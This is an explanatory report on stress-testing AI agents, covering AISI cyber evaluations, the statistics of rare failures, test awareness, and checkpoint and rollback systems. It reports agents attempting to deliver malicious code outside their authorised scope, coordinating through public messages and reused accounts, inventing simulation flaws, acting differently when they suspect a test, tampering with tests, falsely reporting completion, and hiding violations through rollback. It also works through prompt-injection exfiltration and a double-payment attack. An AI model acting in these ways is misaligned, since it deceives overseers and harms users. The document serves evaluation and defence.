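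Testing without filters shows what the model would have done if a filter hadn't stopped the run early. This matters because an attacker may later find a way around the filter. Some agents also work without the usual protections. AISI warns that harm may come from capable agents in internal research or other settings with privileged access. The score without filters matters more for those agents, because fewer protections could stop a harmful action.

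Disabled safeguards mean something different in a test of skill, where attacking is the assigned task. In December 2026 AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. This time AISI kept the internet off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

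Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions that favoured the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections, and no security staff were responding to the attacks. A network configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test shows what the models can do under these conditions, but it provides no evidence that they would attack a network unasked.

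### How much can a number of runs prove?

Ten runs with violations out of 122 is a rate of 8.2 per cent, but another 122 runs would probably give a different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 per cent interval. If they repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a measured rate p in n runs, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

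(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the July test, the formula gives about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. It assumes that every run had the same chance of a violation and that no run affected another, but neither assumption holds here.

The 122 runs covered seven models. Mythos 5 committed violations in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent, with an interval of roughly 11 to 35 per cent). Sol did so in one of 35 (3 per cent, with an interval of about 0.5 to 14.5 per cent). The other five models had no violations in 44 runs in total. The overall rate of 8.2 per cent therefore doesn't describe any particular model, and would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

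The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Because one agent's violation could make the next more likely, the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

An agent with no failures in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, 300 clean runs rule out rates above about 1 per cent. The agent could still have a rate just below that, which would mean almost 100 failures in 10,000 uses.

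The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so a tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring it down to one failure in 10,000. By the same reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 wins out of 12 on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent.

These limits get weaker when the runs share scenarios. Suppose the 300 clean runs consist of 60 scenarios with five runs each. If an agent that behaves well once in a scenario nearly always does so again, the four extra runs add little information. Statisticians estimate the number of independent runs that would be equally informative as:

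n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

m is the number of runs per scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 when runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 when runs of the same scenario always end the same way. With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs give as much information as 100 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. With a correlation of 1, they give as much information as 60 independent runs, and the limit is about 5 per cent.

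In its September test, AISI ran each scenario five times, for roughly 500 runs. If the runs were independent, the interval for Astra's rate would be about 25 to 33 per cent. If the five runs of each scenario always ended the same way, it would be about 21 to 39 per cent. Sol's interval in that worst case is about 3 to 13 per cent, so Astra's rate was clearly higher in these scenarios, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the same evaluation and measured 32 per cent for Astra and 7 per cent for Sol.

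Even with the formula, the measured rate depends on which scenarios were used. They all came from one procedure, whose prompt described the kinds of situation likely to provoke the behaviour. More runs would give a more precise rate for those situations, but no information about, say, an agent that handles customer refunds. The ten scenarios in the permission and scope tests are even less representative, because the researchers chose them for their high rates.

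AISI has published software that helps with parts of this problem. HiBayES is a statistical framework that accounts for the layered structure of a test, such as runs grouped within scenarios. Another tool, optstop, continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Neither can correct for situations that the test's designers didn't think to include.

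### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better or worse than usual, so Järviniemi and colleagues measure two kinds of awareness. They use "evaluation awareness" to mean recognising a test of alignment. This can make a model look safer than it is, because it may work out what the testers want to see and behave accordingly. "Simulation awareness" means recognising that the surroundings are artificial, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because it may behave worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

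In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one training run. That was an early sign that the problem could grow as developers trained more capable models. By late 2026 it had become serious enough to obscure the results of major tests. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the September evaluation on eight models and read their reasoning for statements that the results of their tool calls were fabricated:

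| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Runs in which the model stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Astra's result is hard to interpret because Astra might have held back if it had believed the targets were real. But its stated reasons may not have caused its actions. Souly and colleagues found that it sometimes cited nonexistent errors in the simulation. For example, it dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake for having 63 characters, when it had the correct 64. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. The attack violated its instructions even inside a simulation, because they limited it to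 certain networks.

The low rates for the newer Anthropic models raise the opposite doubt. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45 per cent of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models raised the possibility far more often and attacked far less. Their training may have made them safer, or they may have become better at spotting this kind of test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two explanations.

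A model that suspects it is being tested may act more safely or less safely. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous tasks in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of those in which it didn't. Yet in one case a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to the test, but guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, GLM 5.2 decided that its capabilities were being tested, which encouraged it to try methods outside its permissions.

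All these rates depend on how the researchers look for suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes unprompted awareness, which a model mentions on its own, from prompted awareness, which is its ability to recognise a test when asked. Researchers can miss suspicion because a model may not write it down, and some developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning or very little of it. They can also mistake other remarks for suspicion. If an agent in an office simulation remarks that a colleague's messages come from another AI, it may be correctly describing the fictional office. *Trilemma* uses an extra check to exclude such remarks.

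### Making the test more convincing

Researchers have tried to remove clues that reveal a simulation. For the September test, Souly and colleagues gave the auditor tools for calculating details it had been getting wrong, such as file fingerprints. They also told it to watch for signs that the agent had noticed a mistake, and gave it more turns to replace the faulty result. They judged that realism had improved substantially. But when Järviniemi and colleagues used the same evaluation, Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

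Starting a stress test from a real case provides details that would be hard to invent. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July run from an edited summary and based their simulated tool results on information in the original transcripts. This worked well enough for them to compare seven models, but they left out Astra because its simulation awareness was too high for them to trust the results.

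Agents may also be less likely to suspect a test when they can act and see the consequences. In *SayDo*, models suspected a test in 19 per cent of hazardous episodes with a single exchange, and in 6 per cent of those in which they controlled the robot continuously. However, most of the suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely for a reliable estimate.

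Testers can also use tasks from ordinary work. OpenAI built a simulation from more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. In realistic browsing and office environments, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions. These are the developer's own results. The AISI case study argues that a test like this can still predict an agent's behaviour when a task makes the agent suspicious, because the same task will probably make it suspicious in real use. But ordinary tasks contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that most worry testers.

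The July test suggests that using real services does not solve the problem. The internet and the maintainer were real, but Mythos 5 still described its targets as part of an exercise. Some of its reasons were poor. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. The invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues identified all supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the agent has said that its surroundings are fake.

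## How does rollback restore an earlier state?

Järviniemi and colleagues resumed Mythos 5's July run from an edited summary, using simulated tools. A checkpoint from the run itself would have let them restore more, such as the agent's actual files or even its running programs. How much more depends on the recovery boundary, which differs widely between products that offer "checkpoints".

### What a checkpoint saves

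*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore agents. Each system mainly restores the state of the agent's framework (a ready-made harness that developers build on), the files in the agent's workspace, or the whole machine it works on. The table shows one product of each kind.

| System | What it saves | When it saves | How it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
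| LangGraph (framework) | The conversation, intermediate results and the steps due next | After each step | Loads a checkpoint and runs the later steps again |
| Cline (workspace) | Every file in the project folder | After each file edit or command | Puts back the files, the conversation or both |
| E2B (whole machine) | The sandbox's disk and memory, including running programs | When the developer's code asks for a snapshot | Starts a new sandbox from the snapshot |

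LangChain's LangGraph organises an agent's work as a graph of steps, such as calling the model or running a tool. LangChain's *Checkpointers* gives an example in which two steps produce four checkpoints: one before the input arrives, one after it, and one after each step. If a later step edits the rounding code and the tester then returns to an earlier checkpoint, this restores the conversation but doesn't undo the edit to the file.

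LangGraph may also save less than a tester expects. In its fastest mode, it writes nothing until the run ends, so a crash halfway through leaves no checkpoint. Even in the safest mode, a step can begin before the previous checkpoint reaches permanent storage.

Cline, a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor, stores its checkpoints in a Git repository separate from the project's own. Git is the usual program for recording versions of code. If Cline edits three files in a row, the user gets three checkpoints and can return to any of them. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero", so users can let the agent make changes without approving each one. That is fair for an edit to the rounding code but too optimistic for a command that deletes a file in another folder or stops a running service, because both lie outside Cline's recovery boundary.

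E2B saves the most state of the three. It briefly pauses the sandbox, records its disk and memory, and lets it continue. The pause breaks any open network connections, so the agent's programs have to reconnect. E2B estimates that pausing a sandbox for later use takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory, and resuming it takes about one second.

### Saving only what changed

The simplest way to save a project is to copy the whole folder, but the time this takes grows with the size of the folder, even if the agent has changed one line. Copy-on-write avoids most of that work by copying data only when something changes it. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe a version that stacks the files in layers. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

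1. The original project files sit in a read-only layer, with an empty writable layer above them.
2. The agent opens the rounding code. The file system looks in the top layer first, then searches downwards until it finds the file. It doesn't copy anything yet.
3. The agent edits the code. The file system copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy, so the original stays intact underneath.
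4. The tester requests a checkpoint. The system makes the writable layer read-only and puts a new, empty layer on top of it.
5. The agent makes a second edit, which breaks the program. This edit goes into the new layer.
6. The tester rolls back. The system drops every layer added since the checkpoint and puts an empty writable layer on top of the rest. The agent now sees the rounding code as it was after the first edit.

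Steps 4 and 6 rearrange layers without copying any files, so they take about the same time for a small project as for a huge one. But finding a file takes longer as the stack gets deeper, and a one-line edit to a large file may require copying the entire file. Some file systems copy only the small blocks that changed.

Copy-on-write suits agents because each step usually changes little. In the coding tasks that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed about 0.005 per cent of the file data and 12.2 per cent of the agent process's memory.

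### Why files and memory must go back together

A running program keeps information in memory that it has read from files. Suppose the invoice agent repairs the rounding code and starts the accounts program, which loads the repaired version. The tester then restores the old files and leaves the program running. The file now contains the fault again, but the program still returns 19.99 because it is using the code it loaded earlier. A tester who checks the program's answer would conclude that the repair is still in place.

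A similar problem occurs if the tester restores the program's memory but leaves the newer files. The program may then try to use a file that the agent has since renamed or deleted.

Rebooting is one way to avoid the mismatch. E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots* describes an option that saves the disk and discards the memory. When the sandbox resumes, it restarts from the disk, so no program holds a later version of a file. The snapshot takes less storage, but somebody has to restart every service, and results held only in memory are lost. This works well for a test that starts from a fixed set of files, but badly for one that starts in the middle of a long calculation.

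The conversation can also stop matching the files after a rollback. With Cline's option to restore only the files, the agent's prompt may still include the message that the test passes, although the faulty code is back. Users often want to keep the conversation because it shows what the agent has already tried. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mismatch by adding a note to the prompt after each rollback, describing the restored state and what happened in the attempts that followed that state.

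Planarian also lets the agent decide when to roll back. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could retry from saved points scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. On system and database administration tasks, Guo and colleagues report that saving and restoring added 1 to 3 per cent to completion time. In a stress test, though, an agent could break a rule and then undo the change, so the final files would show no violation. The tester would find it only in the transcript.

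### Undoing each command that fails

Rollback can also run automatically, one command at a time. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. If S(t) is the state before a command and Δ is the change the command makes, the state afterwards is:

- S(t) + Δ if the command succeeds
- S(t) if the command fails

Yan's prototype first checks each command against rules. It runs read-only commands directly and blocks listed destructive ones, such as a command that erases the disk. For any other command, it copies the workspace, runs the command and checks the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. Zero conventionally means success, and if the code is anything else, the prototype restores the copy.

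The exit code is a poor guide to harm because a harmful command that succeeds doesn't count as a failure. Suppose the invoice agent rewrites the software test to expect the wrong total. The edit works, so the command returns zero, and the prototype keeps the new state and deletes the copy it could have restored. The same would happen if the agent deleted a customer's records with a command that wasn't on the blocked list.

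The rule can also undo useful work. Programs that run software tests usually return a non-zero code when a test fails. If the agent edits the rounding code and runs the tests in one command, a single failing test would trigger a rollback that erases the edit, even if the edit had fixed nine other faults.

To evaluate the prototype, Yan used a Python project of about 250 megabytes and ten scenarios. Five contained valid, harmless work, and five contained syntax errors, destructive commands or conflicts between software packages. Yan reports 20 attempts in each of four categories:

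| Type of command | Expected result | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Runs | 20 of 20 |
| Destructive and on the blocked list | Blocked | 20 of 20 |
| Fails and corrupts the state | Rolled back | 20 of 20 |
| Valid change | Kept | 20 of 20 |

Even if the attempts were independent, 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 14 per cent. Many of the attempts must have been repeats, because there were only ten scenarios. The agent's model had only about 26 million parameters, so the test offers little evidence about a capable agent that looks for commands the rules don't cover. None of the four categories includes a harmful command that the rules allow and that succeeds. The results show that the prototype reliably restored the files after the failures that Yan induced, but they don't support the abstract's suggestion that transactions can "guarantee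 safety".

Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan reports the 1.82-second overhead as 14.5 per cent, but it is about 39 per cent of the time without the sandbox. Most of the delay comes from duplicating the 250 megabytes, so a larger project would take longer. Yan's file system supports copy-on-write snapshots, but the prototype used ordinary copying so that it would work on other machines.

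### Restoring a running agent in milliseconds

A two-second delay matters little to a person who rolls back once a day, but it matters more in a tree search, where an agent tries several repairs, returns to the most promising point and branches again. In the searches that Dong and colleagues studied, an average task involved about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. They built DeltaBox to make both operations fast while keeping files and memory in sync.

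DeltaBox waits until the agent has finished an action, so no file is half-written. It then freezes the current file layer and makes a paused copy of the agent's process. This copy initially shares its memory with the original. When the original changes part of that memory, the operating system gives it a separate copy of only that part, so the paused copy stays as it was. In the background, DeltaBox also writes the process to disk with CRIU, a Linux tool for saving running programs.

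To roll back, DeltaBox stops the current agent, switches the files to the old layers and makes a new running process from the frozen one. The new process gets no commands until both the files and the memory are ready. If DeltaBox has deleted the frozen process to save space, it rebuilds the agent from the CRIU file.

The researchers compared DeltaBox with five other methods on recorded attempts to fix bugs in real software. Every method had to restore both files and process state.

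| Method | Mean time to checkpoint | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then repeat all earlier commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker memory snapshot plus a disk snapshot | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU plus a copy of the files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox, which saves a whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
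| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

The first method copies the files only once per task, so its checkpoint time isn't comparable with the others. DeltaBox does its 10.83 milliseconds of checkpoint work while the agent is waiting for the model to reply, so the agent loses no time. A restore from the CRIU file takes 9.29 milliseconds. E2B spends most of its restore time waiting for the agent to respond after the virtual machine resumes. DeltaBox avoids this wait by restoring a process inside a machine that is already running.

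The developers made these measurements themselves, and part of the speed comes from weaker separation between branches. Each E2B branch gets its own virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox puts all the branches of a task into one. The branches therefore share a kernel, which is the same weakness containers have. They also share all files outside the project folder, which DeltaBox doesn't save or restore. If instructions in a hostile file led one agent to change a shared setting, the change could affect the next run and spoil the comparison.

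Many stress tests don't need this speed. By the averages above, E2B would spend about 40 seconds saving and restoring during one of these searches, which is a serious delay. But when a tester saves an agent once and makes a hundred copies, each copy then makes many calls to the model. Those calls take so much longer than the half second spent creating each copy that it's worth giving each one a separate virtual machine.

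### Resetting and replaying a test

For a clean reset between runs, the tester prepares the environment once, saves it, and starts every run from the saved copy. E2B recommends using a template when all the runs need the same known starting point. When building a template, E2B restarts the operating system before saving, which clears out programs left over from set-up and lets the copies start faster. A snapshot is better when the starting point depends on something that happened during a run.

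Scoring can contaminate the environment too, because software tests leave behind caches and temporary files. DeltaBox can save the state before it runs the tests, collect the result, and then roll back, so the agent continues in an environment the tests haven't changed. But a reset restores only what is inside the recovery boundary. If a simulated mail server runs in a separate container, the tester has to reset that container as well, or the agent in the next run may find messages from the previous one.

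A replay from a checkpoint runs the agent again from that point rather than playing back a recording. LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that LangGraph repeats the model calls and outside requests after the checkpoint, and that they may return different results. A tester who wants to know exactly what happened in the original run should read the transcript.

Rerunning the agent from a checkpoint can still help explain a failure. Suppose the invoice agent rewrote the software test at step 45, and the tester restores step 44 and runs the agent from there 50 times. If the agent tampers with the test in 40 of those runs, something in the earlier steps has made tampering likely, and the tester can move back through the checkpoints to find where the rate rises. If it tampers only once, the original failure was probably a rare choice. The tester can also change an instruction at step 44 and see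 whether the rate falls. If the outside services are real, though, every replay may repeat the agent's requests to them, including any payment.

The spacing of the checkpoints determines how precisely a tester can search. By default, LangGraph treats a nested group of steps as a single step. If the agent hands the repair to a sub-agent, the tester can return to just before the handover, but not to a point within the sub-agent's work unless the developer has given the sub-agent its own checkpoints.

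### One agent, a hundred continuations

Branching starts several runs from the same checkpoint. In LangGraph, the user can change some of the saved state at that point, and the original history remains available. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) applies branching to files, so that an agent can try several repairs in parallel. Its branches take no longer to create in a larger project, and the first branch to commit its changes wins. A tester would have to keep the losing branches too, because a failure rate calculated only from the winners would be too low.

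Suppose the invoice agent has worked for 40 steps. It has read the code, found the rounding fault and opened a folder of customer messages. The tester, using a simulated mail server, wants to know whether a hostile file in that folder would make the agent email the customer list to an outside address.

The tester first saves the agent at step 40. A snapshot of the sandbox may not be enough, because test software such as Inspect keeps the conversation in the harness, outside the sandbox. In that case, the tester also needs a checkpoint of the conversation from the same step. Dong and colleagues connected DeltaBox to LangGraph in this way. LangGraph stored the agent's logical state, and DeltaBox stored its files and processes.

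Next, the tester makes 100 copies. E2B's *Sandbox forking* describes a single call that can make up to 100. Some copies may fail to start, so the tester has to count how many did start. Forking works differently in different products. *Vercel Sandbox supports forking* (Codina Segura, Lienard and colleagues, 2026) explains that Vercel's version copies the latest saved state of a running sandbox and ignores its live memory. If the last save was at step 30, all the copies would start from step 30.

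The tester puts the hostile file into 50 copies and leaves the other 50 without it. It doesn't matter which copies get the file, since they are identical. Every copy has its own mail server and the same remaining budget. Suppose the results are:

| Condition | Continuations | Agent sent the customer list | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hostile file | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| Without the hostile file | 50 | 3 | 6% |

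The difference of 30 percentage points estimates how much the file's presence raises the probability that this agent, continuing from this state, sends the list. Everything before step 40 is the same in both groups, so an earlier mistake by the agent can't explain the difference. Randomness in the model's outputs could explain some of it, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 15 to 45 points.

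The agent sometimes sent the list even without the file, perhaps because it misread a customer's request. A tester who ran only the group with the file would blame the file for the full 36 per cent. A third group with a harmless file of the same length would show whether the difference came from the hostile text or from the distraction of having any extra file.

Some of the 50 agents may never open the hostile file, so the 30 points measure the effect of placing it in the folder, which an attacker could do. If the file does nothing until it is opened, the effect of reading it would be larger. Calculating that effect by comparing agents that opened the file with those that didn't could mislead the tester, because the agents that opened it may already have been behaving differently.

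Branching also saves work. If a full run takes 60 steps, 100 separate runs need 6,000 steps, while one run to step 40 followed by 100 continuations of 20 steps each needs 2,040. The separate runs would also reach step 40 in different states, and some might finish the repair before then.

But this test covers only one situation, while separate runs cover a range. At step 40 the agent had already found the fault and had little left to do. At step 10 it hadn't yet found the fault, so it might have searched the customers' messages more thoroughly and followed the hostile instructions more often. To estimate the average effect across the agent's work, the tester has to save many different runs at many steps and continue each one with and without the file.

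## What can rollback not undo?

The 100 copies of the invoice agent could email a customer list without harming anyone, because each copy had its own simulated mail server. In ordinary use, an agent works with banks, mailboxes and databases that belong to other people. Rolling back the agent doesn't undo what it did in these systems, so it can resume with a memory that no longer matches them.

### What the agent resumes with

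Wu and colleagues model an agent as a collection of parts that change separately, such as the conversation, the project files and each running program. If the tester saves a checkpoint at time c and rolls back at a later time r, the agent resumes with:

(s(c), ρ, W(r))

Here s(c) is the state of the saved parts at the checkpoint. ρ is the state of the unsaved parts, which may have kept their latest state or restarted from an older one. W(r) is the state of the outside world at the time of the rollback.

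This combination may never have existed in any uninterrupted run. Rollback can work exactly as its designers intended and still leave the agent relying on a test result or an approval that no longer applies. Wu and colleagues identify five ways this can happen:

- Missing state: the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs to continue safely. Suppose an agent checks a deployment file and records that it passed. After a crash, the harness restores that record but rebuilds the file from its original template, so the agent deploys a file that nobody has checked.
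- Mutually inconsistent state: the restored parts come from different moments. With Cline's option to restore only the files, for example, an agent could submit the old, faulty code because its conversation still shows that the tests passed.
- Outdated assumptions about the outside world: an agent saves a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, rollback brings back the old list, and the agent sends documents to a former employee.
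- Replay that takes a different course: an agent runs a random selection of software tests, one of which finds a defect, but the agent crashes before it records the result. After the rollback, a new selection misses the defect and the agent releases the program. Someone who can trigger rollbacks repeatedly could keep going until the result suits them.
- Forgotten external effects: an agent asks a cloud service for a new access key and crashes before noting which key it received. After the rollback it asks again and gets a second key. The first still works, but the agent has no record of it.

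### One approval, two payments

To show that an attacker could exploit a forgotten effect, Wu and colleagues built an invoice-payment agent in LangGraph, the framework that saves a checkpoint after each step. The payment goes wrong as follows:

1. The user approves an invoice. LangGraph saves a checkpoint in which the payment is authorised but not yet made.
2. The next step submits the payment and then requests a receipt from a separate service. The payment service transfers the money.
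3. The receipt service returns an error. The step hasn't finished, so LangGraph doesn't save a new checkpoint.
4. LangGraph restores the last checkpoint, in which the invoice is approved and unpaid.
5. The agent runs the payment step again, and the payment service transfers the money a second time.

In the experiment, an attacker controlled the receipt service and chose when it failed, but an accidental failure at the same moment would have the same result. The payment service received two valid requests, and LangGraph correctly restored what it had saved. The fault is that recovery rolls back the agent's knowledge of the payment but not the payment itself. An investigator would find both payments in the payment service's records but no trace of the first in the agent's restored state.

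The developer could split the step so that LangGraph saves a checkpoint between the payment and the receipt. A failed receipt would then not cause a duplicate payment, but a crash between the payment and the checkpoint still would. In the researchers' other two attacks, rollback made a genuine security check or permission apply to something it had never covered.

### How often does recovery go wrong?

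Wu and colleagues also looked for the five failures in 347 task traces from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and AgentBench. The tasks include software engineering, database work and simulated household chores. They ran each task on five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. Besides LangGraph, Cline and E2B, they tested CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent that saves project files before changing them.

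For each execution, one randomly chosen checkpoint was restored and the relevant later steps were rerun. A failure counted only if it involved something that could change the task's outcome. The table shows the share of executions with each failure.

| Failure | All five | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 67.2% | 86.5% | 94.5% | 73.2% | 81.8% | 0% |
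| Mutually inconsistent state | 28.2% | 0% | 0% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 0% |
| Outdated assumptions | 11.4% | 28.5% | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 15.9% |
| Replay takes a different course | 67.7% | 65.7% | 79.5% | 63.4% | 79.3% | 50.4% |
| Forgotten external effects | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own state but not the project files, so their checkpoints are often incomplete. They save that state at a single moment, though, which keeps it consistent. Hermes and Cline save the files, which have to match a separate record of the conversation. Cline lets users restore the files or the conversation alone, while Hermes restores the files to any chosen checkpoint but removes only the latest turn of the conversation.

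E2B avoids both problems if the conversation is also inside the sandbox. Even a complete snapshot can't fix the last three failures, and E2B's replays went differently in half of the runs. The researchers say CrewAI had no outdated assumptions because it saves before the agent has learned anything from the outside world.

These figures don't rank the systems by security, since each system saves at different moments. Every agent ran on one model, DeepSeek-V4, and another model might vary more or less on replay. The researchers tested only one checkpoint per trace, so an execution with no failure at that checkpoint could still have one at another. A user would also choose a checkpoint for a reason, perhaps the last one before an obvious mistake.

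The 2.3 per cent for forgotten effects is the least informative figure. Most of the tasks used local files or simulated environments, so few agents produced an external effect that they could forget. The rate could be much higher for an agent that routinely pays invoices. The high rates may overstate the security risk, because a changed outcome doesn't necessarily give an attacker an opportunity. However, when the researchers built attacks from a sample of 30 failures, all 30 succeeded, although the attacks assumed that the agent had installed a malicious set of instructions.

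Vague wording made some of the problems worse. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on outside circumstances, most often "now" and "current state". After a rollback, "now" refers to a later time than it did when the agent saved it. An agent that recorded the date or the file version would avoid some of these errors with almost no extra work.

### Act first or save first?

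A developer might try to prevent the double payment by saving the checkpoint before the agent pays. Wu and colleagues tested saving the checkpoint before and after the action in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources. They caused a failure between the two steps, then resumed the agent.

When the agent acted before saving, a crash between the two steps caused errors in 90 workflows, because the agent had no record of the action and could repeat it. When it saved first, a crash caused errors in 93, because the checkpoint recorded an action that never happened and the agent skipped it. These counts don't measure how often such crashes would occur. Changing the order replaces one error with the other, so a developer can choose the less harmful one. For example, a developer might save first for reminder emails, where a missed message matters less than a duplicate,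 and act first for safety alerts, where a missed message matters more.

### Making a repeated request count once

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if the request is repeated. If the invoice agent sends the key "invoice-1042-payment" with its request, the payment service makes the payment and stores the key. When the same request arrives again with that key, the service returns the original result without paying again.

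*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much these keys help. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked with simulated services for billing, email and other business tasks. Li made the services fail in controlled ways and counted the real effects in a ledger that the agents couldn't see. None of the 25,930 runs involved rollback, so the agents kept their memory of what they had sent.

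When a request succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models produced a duplicate in 0.5 per cent of runs, because they nearly always checked before trying again. But when the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they produced duplicates in 56 per cent of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the agents saw no error that would have prompted a check, and the rate was 74 per cent.

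Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of a delayed request. Suppose a request times out, and the agent can't tell whether it was lost or will arrive after a delay δ. If the agent always completes the task within time T when the request is lost, it must resend the request by then. If new effects take a time λ to become visible and δ is greater than T + λ, the two situations look identical until the agent resends. The agent will then also resend when the first request is still on its way, which causes a duplicate.

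Waiting works if the service guarantees a short maximum delay, but few do. When Li simulated delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking avoided duplicates and completed the task in 84 per cent of runs, taking 50 simulated minutes on average. Software that automatically attached idempotency keys did the same in 94 per cent of runs, taking a minute and a half.

Across the faults Li tested, accepting keys for every action lowered the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second. In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

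Rollback can also erase the agent's record of the key along with its record of the payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent generated its reference number after the checkpoint, so after the rollback it generated a different one and the bank accepted the second transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a rollback and in none of the ten without.

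The key therefore has to survive the rollback. In the LangGraph case, the developer could create it when the user approves the invoice and save it in the same checkpoint. The harness could also calculate a key from the request, but some inputs can change after a rollback. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) include the full content of the request and a time period, so a restored agent gets a new key if it words its email slightly differently or resumes in the next period.

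*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) builds each key from selected fields only, so unimportant changes of wording need not matter. Its software stores each key for 24 hours by default, and a repeat after that counts as a new request. Two genuine requests with the same details on the same day count as one. Keys also work only if the service accepts them, and many services don't.

### Holding effects back

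A database transaction can group actions so that they all take effect or none do, but it covers only the database's own records. Some researchers therefore have the harness delay external effects until the rest of the task has succeeded.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks the task as a whole before releasing them. In one example, an agent reads error logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team. Each action looks reasonable alone, so someone who approves them one by one could miss that the secret has reached the message. In 45 workflows with risks of this sort, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, compared with 14 for methods adapted from existing defences. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so Cordon may do worse on risks they didn't anticipate.

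Holding back every action would make many tasks impossible, because the agent often needs a real answer before it can continue. Atomix, a system by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), handles each action according to how easily it can be reversed. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the flight and hotel reservations immediately and cancels them if a later step fails. It holds the confirmation email until the whole booking succeeds.

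The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, for example because a later step failed:

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |

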